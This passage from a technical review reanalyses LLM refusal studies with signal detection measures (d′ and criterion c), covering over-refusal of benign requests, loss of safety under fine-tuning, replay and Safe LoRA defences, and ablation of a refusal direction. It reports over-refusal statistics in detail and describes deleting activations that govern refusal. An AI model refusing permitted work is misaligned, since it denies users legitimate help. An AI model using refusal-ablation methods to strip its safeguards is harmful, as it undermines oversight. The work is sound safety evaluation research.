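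Nineteen models, as they stood in May 2026, answered each of the 141 requests five times. Weidener and colleagues computed J as the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. The table shows six of the models. The author calculated the last two columns from the published rates, assuming 235 answers per model for each kind of request and using the log-linear correction throughout.

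| | Overall refusal rate | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 | 0.30 | −1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 | 2.14 | −1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.67 | 3.30 | −1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 | 0.95 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 | 2.75 | 0.48 |
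| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 42.1% | 4.3% | 0.38 | 1.50 | 0.95 |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, so it had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models but ranked thirteenth by J. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Weidener and colleagues conclude that refusal rate is a misleading proxy for safety, and the Kimi result alone is strong evidence for that.

Using J as the replacement is more questionable. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini ranks above Claude Opus 4.7 on J but below it on d′. GPT-5.4 Mini missed more than half of the dual-use requests, while Opus 4.7 missed none but refused three quarters of the benign ones. J puts these very different failures on one scale by giving a percentage point of either error equal weight.

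From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, and J fell by 65%. Weidener and colleagues describe this as a loss of discrimination, but the published figures also fit a change of threshold alone. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so the hit rate had no room to rise. If Opus 4.5's d′ is 3.30 and Opus 4.7 differs only in having a lower threshold, the ROC equation predicts a hit rate of 99.997% at a false-refusal rate of 76.6%. That would almost certainly show up as 100% in 235 answers. The fall in d′ from 3.30 to 2.14 is no better evidence of lost discrimination, because the correction for perfect scores caps the hit rate at the same value in both versions. Only a harder set of dangerous requests could show whether discrimination had changed. The practical complaint stands either way, because Opus 4.7 refused far more benign requests from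 scientists with no measured gain in return.

These rates also describe the whole service, not necessarily the model itself. Some of the refusals came from filters around the model, and 99.8% of those from Anthropic's service came with the same kind of reason. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a few standard templates.

J also depends on the choice of positive cases, so a published J is hard to interpret without a description of the harmful requests used to compute it. Because the dual-use requests have a legitimate research purpose, Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse and recomputed J with these instead. J rose from 0.13 to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 0.06 to 0.89 for Nemotron 3 Super, but fell from 0.38 to 0.06 for GPT-5.4 Mini. A model can recognise an openly dangerous request without distinguishing between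 two research requests that differ only in the protein, and the reverse apparently happens too.

### d′ alone

Replacing J with d′ solves the problem of the moving threshold, but d′ carries no information about where the threshold is. Model A's d′ would still be 2.56 if its threshold were so high that it refused only 4% of harmful requests and about one benign request in 100,000. This model would be as good a detector as Model A, in the sense that changing the threshold would recover Model A's performance, but as a product it would have practically no safeguards.

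The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives a milder example from real models. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, and DeepSeek-R1-7B to 29.7%. Their d′ values are fairly close, at 3.97 and 3.33. Most of the difference is in c, which is −0.76 for Llama and 1.13 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's threshold moved until it refused as many harmless prompts as Llama, its harmful compliance would fall to about 1.8% by the ROC equation. Someone choosing between these models as released needs to know c at least as much as d′, and both can be calculated if a report gives the rates of harmful compliance and of refusal on harmless prompts.

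### Do the two errors trade off?

Two large comparisons of models seem to conflict on whether safety comes with over-refusal. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of toxic and of harmless prompts across 32 models, which suggests that it does. Al Hasan and Biswas compared false refusals with harmful compliance across 21 models and found a correlation of −0.03. If the models differed mainly in caution, this correlation should be strongly negative, since cautious models would have many false refusals and few harmful answers. They conclude that the two failures are effectively orthogonal, and that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how it handles harmful prompts.

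That conclusion does not necessarily follow from their figures. The table gives four of their models, with d′ and c values that this report's author calculated from the published OR-Bench rates. The calculation counts every safe output on a toxic prompt as a hit, whether the model refused or answered harmlessly.

| | Benign refused | Harmful compliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.36 | −0.27 |
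| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 3.97 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.33 | 1.13 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.43 | −0.48 |

Llama and DeepSeek show a clear trade-off, since each makes more of one error and less of the other. Qwen and Airavata don't, because Airavata is much worse on both. A sample of pairs like Llama and DeepSeek would show a strong negative correlation between the two error rates, while a sample of pairs like Qwen and Airavata would show a strong positive one. A mixture can produce a correlation near zero even though every model in it would trade one error for the other if its threshold moved.

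The formulas for d′ and c make this exact. Rearranging them gives each error rate on the z scale:

z(miss rate) = c − d′/2

z(FA) = −c − d′/2

A higher c raises misses and lowers false refusals, while a higher d′ lowers both. Across any group of models, the covariance of the two errors on this scale is therefore

¼ Var(d′) − Var(c)

The covariance is zero when the standard deviation of d′ is exactly twice that of c. For the 21 models in the audit, the standard deviations are about 1.09 for d′ and 0.64 for c, which is close to that ratio, and the correlation on the z scale is −0.16 (author's calculation from the full table of results, with the log-linear correction). We would expect a near-zero correlation from models that differ a good deal in both d′ and c, so it is not evidence that a model's threshold can be moved without a trade-off.

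The published correlation of −0.03 also depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Leaving Llama-3.3-70B, which also served as the judge, out of the full table of 22 models reproduces that figure. Leaving out Airavata as well changes it to −0.40, although with only 20 models that could still be due to chance. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values and is closer to what Cui and colleagues used, is −0.31 for the 21 models including Airavata. Airavata's position also depends on the test, since it refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but under 3% of XSTest's.

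Even −0.31 is far from the −0.89 that would match Cui and colleagues' result. The choice of models probably explains part of the gap. If most of their 32 models came from developers with similar abilities but different policies, c would vary more than d′ and the trade-off would dominate.

The two studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both kinds of prompt, so a general inclination to refuse raised both rates. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as a success, so a model could do well without refusing. This makes the two errors less closely related, and the d′ values in the table partly reflect an ability to answer safely. For harmless prompts, Cui and colleagues used only OR-Bench's hard subset, while Al Hasan and Biswas used the whole collection.

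Measurement error weakens the correlation further. Only 655 of the prompts were toxic, so Qwen's 0.16% corresponds to about one harmful answer and Llama's 0.30% to about two. When Al Hasan and Biswas had a second model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed closely on false refusals across models and benchmarks (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. That difference alone lowers the model's d′ from 4.43 to 3.64 (author's calculation), a change larger than the gap between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B.

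## Threshold shift or lost discrimination: the replay experiments

When fine-tuning makes a model comply with more harmful requests, the model may have become worse at recognising them or only more reluctant to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful compliance, false refusals and task performance on the same fine-tuned models, which is enough to estimate d′ and c for each model. They were studying what two kinds of replay contribute, one that trains a model to imitate supplied refusals and one that trains it to imitate the base model.

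### Three tasks and a buffer of safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the three tasks (code, German news and science questions) one after another, with three passes through 5,000 examples for each task. After each task, they merged the new LoRA adapter into the model and trained the next adapter on the merged model.

The safety data were a fixed buffer of 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts with suitable responses. The buffer paired 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 benign prompts with helpful answers. The benign prompts were of a kind that models tend to refuse wrongly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only prompts that the base model already handled correctly. They mixed the whole buffer into the data for every task, so one in eleven training examples was a safety example.

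They then switched two training signals on and off independently, which gives four conditions.

| | Without supervised replay | With supervised replay |
|---|---|---|
| **Without distillation** | Plain fine-tuning | ER (experience replay) |
| **With distillation** | DER (dark experience replay) | DER++ |

All four conditions cover the same three task orders, and plain fine-tuning and DER++ also cover the other three possible orders. Because the replay conditions process more examples, they make 1,032 weight updates per task, against 936 for plain fine-tuning. To check whether the extra updates matter, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain fine-tuning again with the same batches and number of updates as the replay conditions, but no safety signal. Average harmful compliance changed by at most 3.3 percentage points and false refusals by at most 2.9, far less than the main differences between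 the conditions.

### The loss function

A single formula covers all four conditions:

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(X_r), Y_r) + α · MSE(f(X_r), Z_r)

Here f is the model being trained. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, where X is the task prompts, Y is the wanted responses, and CE is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the response tokens.

The second term, supervised replay, applies the same loss to the buffer's prompts X_r and their supplied responses Y_r, which trains the model to refuse the buffer's harmful requests and answer its benign ones.

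The third term is distillation. Before fine-tuning, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the base model over the buffer and stored its logits, Z_r. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary at each position, before converting them into probabilities. MSE is the mean squared error between the stored logits and those of the model in training, averaged over positions and vocabulary.

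The coefficients α and β are each 0 or 1. Plain fine-tuning sets both to 0, ER sets only β to 1, DER sets only α to 1, and DER++ sets both to 1.

The distillation term comes from *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), by Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, who designed it for image classifiers that learn one task after another. A classifier's scores for the wrong answers contain information that a label alone leaves out, for example that a handwritten 2 looks somewhat like a 3. They matched logits because converting them to probabilities loses some of that information. Their stored scores come from many points in training, whereas here they all come from the base model.

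ER's cross-entropy term keeps falling as a refusal becomes more probable, even if the model already refuses. DER's squared-error term is lowest when the logits equal the base model's, so it rises if the model becomes more likely to refuse than the base model. One would therefore expect ER to make the model more cautious than the base model and DER to keep it about as cautious.

### Both errors, side by side

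That is roughly what happened. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the three shared task orders. Harmful compliance was measured on 240 HarmBench requests. The code score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's code matches a reference. Its average covers every order with complete results.

| | Harmful compliance | XSTest benign refused | OR-Bench hard refused | Code score |
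|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, base | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 9.8 |
| Plain | 69.6 ± 10.1% | 2.8 ± 0.7% | 3.9 ± 1.8% | 54.1 |
| DER | 46.7 ± 3.8% | 7.9 ± 0.8% | 18.1 ± 2.3% | 53.9 |
| ER | 1.0 ± 0.9% | 28.0 ± 2.8% | 66.4 ± 2.8% | 53.2 |
| DER++ | 7.1 ± 1.1% | 17.3 ± 0.5% | 60.5 ± 3.5% | 53.6 |
| **Llama**, base | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% | 7.3 |
| Plain | 38.3 ± 16.8% | 3.5 ± 2.0% | 11.1 ± 1.8% | 52.8 |
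| DER | 4.9 ± 1.7% | 4.5 ± 0.6% | 74.9 ± 1.5% | 53.9 |
| ER | 1.2 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 2.7% | 77.2 ± 1.4% | 53.4 |
| DER++ | 1.4 ± 0.6% | 10.5 ± 1.6% | 72.3 ± 4.0% | 53.7 |

On Mistral, ER nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but the model then refused two thirds of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, up from 13%. DER kept both rates near the base model's, so it also kept each base model's weaknesses. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless ones.

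None of this shows in the code scores, which are within about a point of one another on each model. Summarisation and science scores also stayed above the base model's. Replay slightly reduced forgetting of earlier tasks, to at most 1.2 points on average, compared with up to 2.3 for plain fine-tuning.

Plain fine-tuning had the opposite effect to ER, making both models more likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Llama's refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which on its own would look like a fix for over-refusal.

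The contrast between ER and DER persisted when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds. Harmful compliance varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points. False refusals varied more. On Llama, ER refused 83.8 ± 4.7% of the hard harmless prompts and DER refused 72.5 ± 4.6%, a larger gap than in the table.

### The same results as d′ and c

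OR-Bench contains both the harmless and the toxic prompts that a detection test needs. Cui and colleagues used a safety vote to select the harmless prompts from a set of rewrites, and the toxic prompts are mostly rewrites that failed the vote. The two kinds are therefore similar in wording and subject, which makes them hard for a detector to separate by style.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested their final models on 320 of the toxic prompts and 500 of the hard harmless ones. The author calculated d′ and c from the average rates, using 1 minus the harmful-compliance rate as the hit rate. No correction was applied because none of the rates is 0 or 1. The last column shows the harmful-compliance rate that the ROC equation predicts at the observed false-refusal rate, assuming that only the threshold moved and d′ stayed at the base model's value.

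| | Harmful compliance | Benign refused | d′ | c | Compliance predicted from threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, base | 43.1% | 13.0% | 1.30 | 0.48 | – |
| Plain | 75.8% | 4.0% | 1.05 | 1.23 | 67.4% |
| DER | 37.4% | 18.1% | 1.23 | 0.30 | 34.9% |
| ER | 2.0% | 66.4% | 1.63 | −1.24 | 4.2% |
| DER++ | 8.3% | 61.5% | 1.09 | −0.84 | 5.6% |
| **Llama**, base | 4.1% | 72.4% | 1.14 | −1.17 | – |
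| Plain | 28.6% | 12.3% | 1.73 | 0.30 | 50.6% |
| DER | 2.9% | 74.9% | 1.22 | −1.28 | 3.5% |
| ER | 2.5% | 77.2% | 1.21 | −1.35 | 2.9% |
| DER++ | 4.7% | 72.3% | 1.08 | −1.13 | 4.1% |

The conditions differ far more in threshold (c) than in discrimination (d′). On Mistral, c varies by about 2.5 across conditions and d′ by about 0.6. On Llama, c varies by about 1.7 and d′ by about 0.6.

By this measure, ER's success on Mistral is mostly a threshold shift. ER cut harmful compliance by 41 points, from 43.1% to 2.0%, and a threshold shift alone would have cut it by 39. DER++ did slightly worse than a threshold shift alone. At DER++'s false-refusal rate, the base model's ROC curve predicts 5.6% harmful compliance, but DER++ had 8.3%.

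Plain fine-tuning of Llama gave the most surprising result. Harmful compliance rose from 4.1% to 28.6%, yet d′ also rose, from 1.14 to 1.73. The fine-tuned model refused 12.3% of the harmless prompts. If the base model's threshold had shifted to match that refusal rate, it would have complied with about half of the toxic prompts, far more than the fine-tuned model did. On this test, plain fine-tuning made Llama much less cautious but no worse at distinguishing toxic prompts from harmless ones.

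The criterion c also helps explain how the two replay signals combine. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the effects are not additive. Supervised replay lowered Mistral's HarmBench compliance by 69 points on its own but by only 40 when distillation was already present. Percentage points exaggerate this interaction on Llama, because DER had already reduced compliance to 4.9%, leaving little to remove. But the interaction also appears in c, which has no floor. On OR-Bench, supervised replay lowered Mistral's c by 2.46 without distillation and by 1.13 with it. Llama's c changed by −1.65 without distillation and by +0.15 with it, so distillation kept Llama's threshold almost exactly where it was in the base model.

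### How firm are the differences in d′?

A d′ from a few hundred prompts has a sizeable margin of error. For n_h harmful and n_b benign requests, the usual approximation to its variance is

Var(d′) = H(1 − H) / [n_h φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [n_b φ(z(FA))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In an example from *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, a test with only 14 signals and 14 noise trials gives a d′ of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50. For the OR-Bench table, the standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.17 if each average counts as a single run (author's calculation). This is cautious, since the averages cover three or six runs and every condition faced the same prompts.

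Llama's d′ rose by 0.58 under plain fine-tuning, a clear increase with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.92. Mistral's d′ fell by 0.25 under plain fine-tuning and rose by 0.33 under ER, but both changes are less than two standard errors. The rise under ER is especially fragile because it depends on about six harmful answers per run. Seven more would bring d′ down to the base model's level.

The OR-Bench averages are also mismatched, because those for plain fine-tuning and DER++ cover six task orders, while those for ER and DER cover three. Two of those three end with science questions, the task that did the most damage when it came last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report HarmBench results for the same three orders in every condition, which allows a check. The author combined these results with the matching false-refusal rates on OR-Bench's hard prompts. Again, c varies much more than d′.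 On Mistral, c runs from −1.37 to 1.14 and d′ from 0.99 to 1.90. On Llama, c runs from −1.50 to 0.46 and d′ from 0.98 to 1.61.

ER looks better in this version. Mistral's d′ is 1.07 for the base model and 1.90 for ER, a difference of about three standard errors, so supervised replay may have improved Mistral's discrimination as well as lowering its threshold. Llama's d′ also rises, from 0.98 to 1.51. But ER's harmful compliance is so close to zero for both models that two or three answers determine the result. A larger or harder set of harmful requests would be needed to tell whether discrimination improved.

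In a smaller experiment with a third model, Gemma-2-9B, plain fine-tuning in one task order raised HarmBench compliance from 2.1% to 15.4% and lowered refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts from 79.0% to 60.6%. The threshold rose, as in the other two models, with c going from −1.42 to −0.64. But d′ fell from 1.23 to 0.75, by about two standard errors (author's calculation). Plain fine-tuning made refusal less likely in all three models, but its effect on discrimination had no consistent direction.

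### What the calculation assumes

The hit rate in these figures measures how often answers to toxic prompts were judged harmless, not how often the model refused. HarmBench's classifier made that judgement, while a separate model, WildGuard, decided whether answers to harmless prompts were refusals. A vague or useless answer to a toxic prompt therefore counts as a hit even without a refusal. For this reason, Lee and colleagues never infer refusals from safety labels. In their experiments, refusal and safety labels disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and 92% of those answers were rated safe but contained no recognisable refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers, for which safety labels are unreliable.

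The error can also go the other way. On 60 of the toxic prompts, WildGuard labelled 72% of base Mistral's answers as refusals, whereas its harmful-compliance rate on all 320 implies a refusal rate of 57%.

The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much, particularly for Llama's rise in d′. OR-Bench based its hard subset on refusals by models including Llama-2-70b and Llama-3-70b, so the subset concentrates the kind of mistakes that Llama models make. Almost any training that changes which harmless prompts Llama refuses would reduce its errors on such a set and so raise d′. With XSTest's harmless prompts instead, Llama's d′ falls from 3.40 to 2.30 in the same comparison (author's calculation).

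The OR-Bench result shows that higher compliance with harmful prompts doesn't prove that discrimination has been lost, and that whether a test finds such a loss can depend on which harmless prompts it uses. The result doesn't establish that fine-tuning on code, German news and science makes Llama better at recognising harm.

Each condition also provides only one operating point. Nobody varied the base model's threshold, so the ROC curve it is predicted to follow is an assumption. If the evidence distribution were narrower for harmful requests than for benign ones, lowering the threshold would raise d′, and ER's apparent gain on Mistral could come from the threshold alone.

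### An earlier replay experiment with a different result

Alssum and colleagues had already tested DER under conditions that gave fine-tuning more chance to damage discrimination. They did the safety training themselves, starting from pretrained models and using 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts. They then fine-tuned on one task at a time. In the tests that measured both errors, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

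Llama-2-7B fine-tuned this way on maths problems complied with 76.7% of harmful requests and refused 1.3% of harmless ones. With DER, it complied with 2.3% of harmful requests and refused 14.4% of harmless ones. If the hit rate is again 1 minus harmful compliance, d′ rises from 1.50 to 3.06 and c falls from 1.48 to −0.47 (author's calculation). Results were similar for film reviews and code, where d′ was between 1.2 and 1.5 for plain fine-tuning and between 2.9 and 3.1 for DER. Here replay produced a lower threshold and much better discrimination than plain fine-tuning.

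The harmful data are a likely reason for the difference. Examples that reward compliance with harmful requests teach the model to treat those requests like any others, which is a loss of discrimination, while code and news summaries don't teach this. The comparison shows that DER discriminated better than the damaged model, but not how much of the original discrimination DER kept, because Alssum and colleagues don't include the safety-trained model's own rates.

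Learning without Forgetting, another method in their results, refused far fewer harmless prompts than DER. Its harmful compliance was lower than DER's on film reviews but higher on maths and code. The method uses no safety examples and penalises changes in the model's last layer of activations on the new task's data. On maths, it complied with 2.7% of harmful prompts and refused 3.0% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 3.81 and a c close to 0. When the harmful share of the data was raised to 20%, its harmful compliance jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

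### Changing the mix of safety examples

If supervised replay mainly moves the threshold, the ratio of harmful to benign examples in the buffer should control how far it moves. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on Mistral with DER++ in two task orders. They kept the buffer at 500 examples but changed the mix from 70% harmful and 30% benign to 50% of each.

| | Buffer (harmful : benign) | HarmBench compliance | OR-Bench hard refused | d′ | c |
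|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, news, code | 70 : 30 | 8.3% | 58.8% | 1.16 | −0.80 |
| | 50 : 50 | 13.8% | 48.0% | 1.14 | −0.52 |
| News, code, science | 70 : 30 | 6.7% | 64.6% | 1.12 | −0.94 |
| | 50 : 50 | 7.9% | 50.0% | 1.41 | −0.71 |

The author calculated the last two columns from the rates beside them. In the first order, the extra benign examples raised the threshold and left discrimination unchanged, so the model refused fewer benign requests but also fewer harmful ones. In the second order, d′ also rose by 0.29, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.19, so the rise could be noise. The threshold rose in both orders, as expected. Two runs on one model are too few to say whether a balanced buffer also improves discrimination.

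### SafeLoRA

Replay is not the only method with this side effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA, in which Hsu and colleagues project a layer's correction onto the direction of safety training if its cosine similarity to the projected version is below a threshold τ. (This threshold decides which weights to edit and has nothing to do with the threshold for refusing.)

With τ at 0.5, Llama's average HarmBench compliance fell from 38.3% under plain fine-tuning to 20.3%, while its refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. By the author's calculation, c fell from 0.46 to −0.34 and d′ from 1.52 to 0.99, close to the base model's d′ of 0.98 on the same tests. Safe LoRA thus moved Llama part of the way back to the base model's caution and, on these tests, removed all of the apparent gain in discrimination from fine-tuning. If that gain came from how the hard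 prompts were selected, losing it matters little.

The same setting did not help on Mistral, where harmful compliance averaged 72.4%, slightly above the 69.6% for plain fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried other values in one task order, and compliance was 77.5% at τ = 0.1, 72.9% at 0.3, 77.5% at 0.5 and 50.4% at 1.0, where the method projects every correction. The last figure is close to the base model's 52.1%. Projection may have restored the safety training, or it may have removed most of what the model had learned from the new tasks. Telling which happened would require task scores, which they did not measure for Safe LoRA.

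They present this as a sensitivity test rather than a fair comparison with replay, which seems right. They used one value of τ for both models, although Hsu and colleagues found that Llama-2 needed projection in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3 in up to 35%. They also projected the adapters only after all training had finished, so each later adapter was fitted to earlier ones that had not yet been projected.

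### Keeping the refusal direction

Several methods try to preserve refusal by protecting the model's internal representation of it. They build on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the activations of each of 13 open models governs refusal. Deleting that direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked this direction through fine-tuning. To find it in each model, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over 112 toxic OR-Bench prompts and subtracted the average over 112 harmless XSTest prompts. They measured how far the direction had turned by its cosine similarity to the base model's direction, where 1 means it had not turned. They then scaled each model's own direction to a unit vector r̂, removed it from every activation x by replacing x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx,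 and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts disappeared.

| | Similarity to base direction | HarmBench compliance | Refusals removed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, plain | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| **Llama**, plain | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| ER | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| DER | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
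| DER++ | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

Similarity to the base direction is a poor guide to behaviour. On Mistral, plain fine-tuning and ER turned the direction by almost the same amount, and one complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%. DER and DER++ both kept the direction nearly intact and still differed by 40 points. (The negative figure for plain Mistral means that refusals increased after the deletion. The model refused only 15% of the prompts to begin with, so a few extra refusals make a large relative change.)

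Deleting the direction removed 69% of refusals in the base Llama model but only 6% after ER, and this result was stable across three seeds. The extracted direction still separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones used to find it, so the model had not lost the distinction. Refusal may have depended on several directions after ER, or on a single one that is easier to find at another layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined one layer per model and 60 test prompts, which is not enough to tell.

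Methods such as RefusalGuard, which penalise changes along the base model's refusal directions, therefore still need a behavioural test even when they preserve those directions. Under DER, Mistral kept the base model's representation and its mistakes. A model can also lose much of that representation and refuse nearly every harmful request, along with two thirds of the hard harmless ones.

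## Training methods that try to improve discrimination

Supervised replay made Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models safer mostly by lowering their threshold, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts also mainly move the threshold. Better discrimination requires training that moves harmful and benign requests apart, so that the two curves of evidence overlap less. In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do this by training one extra token (about 4,096 numbers) in front of the input while the model's weights stay fixed. The three methods below instead change the safety examples or add a training stage before them.

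All three studies concern how a model first learns to refuse, and most of the experiments start from models with little or no safety training. None then fine-tuned the resulting models for a new task, so the results are more relevant to choosing which safety examples to mix into fine-tuning data than to how well refusal survives later training.

### Why both refusal rates rise together

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe answers to more than 90% of toxic prompts. They also refused more than 20% of borderline-benign prompts, even though the training data contained no example of refusing a harmless request.

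Their explanation starts with the effect of one training step on a prompt outside that step. Suppose the step trains the model to give response y to prompt x. For another prompt x′, the log-probabilities of the first token of the response change by approximately

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which measures how far the model's output for x is from the wanted response. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K is the product of the gradients of the logits for x′ and x with respect to the weights, so it is large when the same weights strongly affect the output for both prompts. If K is close to zero, learning to refuse x has almost no effect on x′. If K is large, the model also becomes more likely to refuse x′. Lu and colleagues considered only the first token because it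 largely determines whether the rest of the response is a refusal.

They estimated K for 25 toxic, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between toxic and borderline prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training, so each new refusal example also pushed borderline prompts towards refusal.

The size of the spillover to benign requests determines how much of the change is a threshold shift. If training raises the evidence of harm by δ for harmful requests and by kδ for benign ones, z(H) rises by δ and z(FA) by kδ. Discrimination changes by (1 − k)δ and the criterion by −½(1 + k)δ. Training therefore only moves the threshold when k is 1, but also improves discrimination when k is smaller.

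*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the first case. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, with no benign examples. Unsafe answers on three general sets of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. The model became far more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If every safe answer counts as a hit, c went from 0.71 to −1.82 and d′ from 2.69 to 2.35 (author's calculation).

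Spillover also depends on how closely a harmless request resembles the training examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They call the result a refusal trigger. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" Llama-3 model, modified to refuse very little, rejected 3.6% of these triggers before safety training and all of them after training on harmful examples alone. When the training data also included ordinary benign examples, it rejected 71.4% of the triggers but only 45.4% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details.

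In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from harmful training examples with two gradients for a borderline prompt, one that would teach a refusal and one that would teach a helpful answer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful examples were closer in direction to the refusal gradient than to the helpful-answer gradient. A training step on harmful data therefore tends to raise log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer) for the borderline prompt, even when the training set also contains that prompt with a helpful answer.

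The equation suggests how each of the three methods works. Contrastive refinement tries to reduce K between harmful and borderline prompts. Training without the stock refusal sentence changes G, because the safety examples no longer all train the model to begin with the same words. Trigger-matched data change neither K nor G, but add training steps in the opposite direction on harmless prompts with a high K.

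### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues' method, DCR (discernment via contrastive refinement), adds a short stage before ordinary safety training:

1. They take the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and 500 toxic prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for safety training.
2. They record each prompt's activations at a middle layer and compare prompts by cosine similarity. The loss pushes similarity above 0.75 for two prompts of the same kind and below 0.25 for a toxic and a harmless one. Pairs that miss their target by more get a stronger push.
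3. During this stage they freeze all later layers. They then carry out the usual training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals.

The new stage takes less than a minute of GPU time. Lu and colleagues compared safety training that includes DCR with the same training without it (plain) and with a version that adds the XSTest prompts, paired with helpful answers, to the ordinary training data (augmented). The table uses their results on 938 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts. The last column uses XSTest instead of OR-Bench, but both DCR and the augmented version were trained on the XSTest prompts. The author calculated d′ and c, counting safe answers to toxic prompts as hits.

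| | Unsafe answers | OR-Bench refused | d′ | c | d′ with XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B**, plain | 28% | 28% | 1.17 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Augmented | 23% | 31% | 1.23 | −0.12 | 1.41 |
| DCR | 19% | 17% | 1.83 | 0.04 | 2.93 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, plain | 5% | 66% | 1.23 | −1.03 | 2.06 |
| Augmented | 5% | 47% | 1.72 | −0.78 | 2.29 |
| DCR | 6% | 29% | 2.11 | −0.50 | 3.03 |
| **Llama-3-8B**, plain | 7% | 41% | 1.70 | −0.62 | 2.28 |
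| Augmented | 9% | 41% | 1.57 | −0.56 | 2.34 |
| DCR | 9% | 15% | 2.38 | −0.15 | 2.82 |

On the smallest model, the gain over plain safety training is entirely in discrimination, because both errors fell and c barely changed. The two larger models gained in discrimination and also became less inclined to refuse. A threshold shift alone would have reduced their safety much more. If the plain Qwen2.5-7B model's threshold were raised until it refused only 29% of the OR-Bench prompts, the ROC equation predicts that it would answer about 25% of toxic prompts unsafely, compared with 6% for DCR.

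The gains in d′ on OR-Bench, between 0.67 and 0.88, are many times their standard errors of about 0.1. The gains are smaller on some other sets. For Llama-3-8B, d′ rose by only 0.11 with PHTest's harmless prompts and by 0.04 with OKTest's, which is within the margin of error. The paper's figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B are also inconsistent. Its compliance on OR-Bench is 83% in the main results, which are used here, but 93% in two supplementary tables for what looks like the same model.

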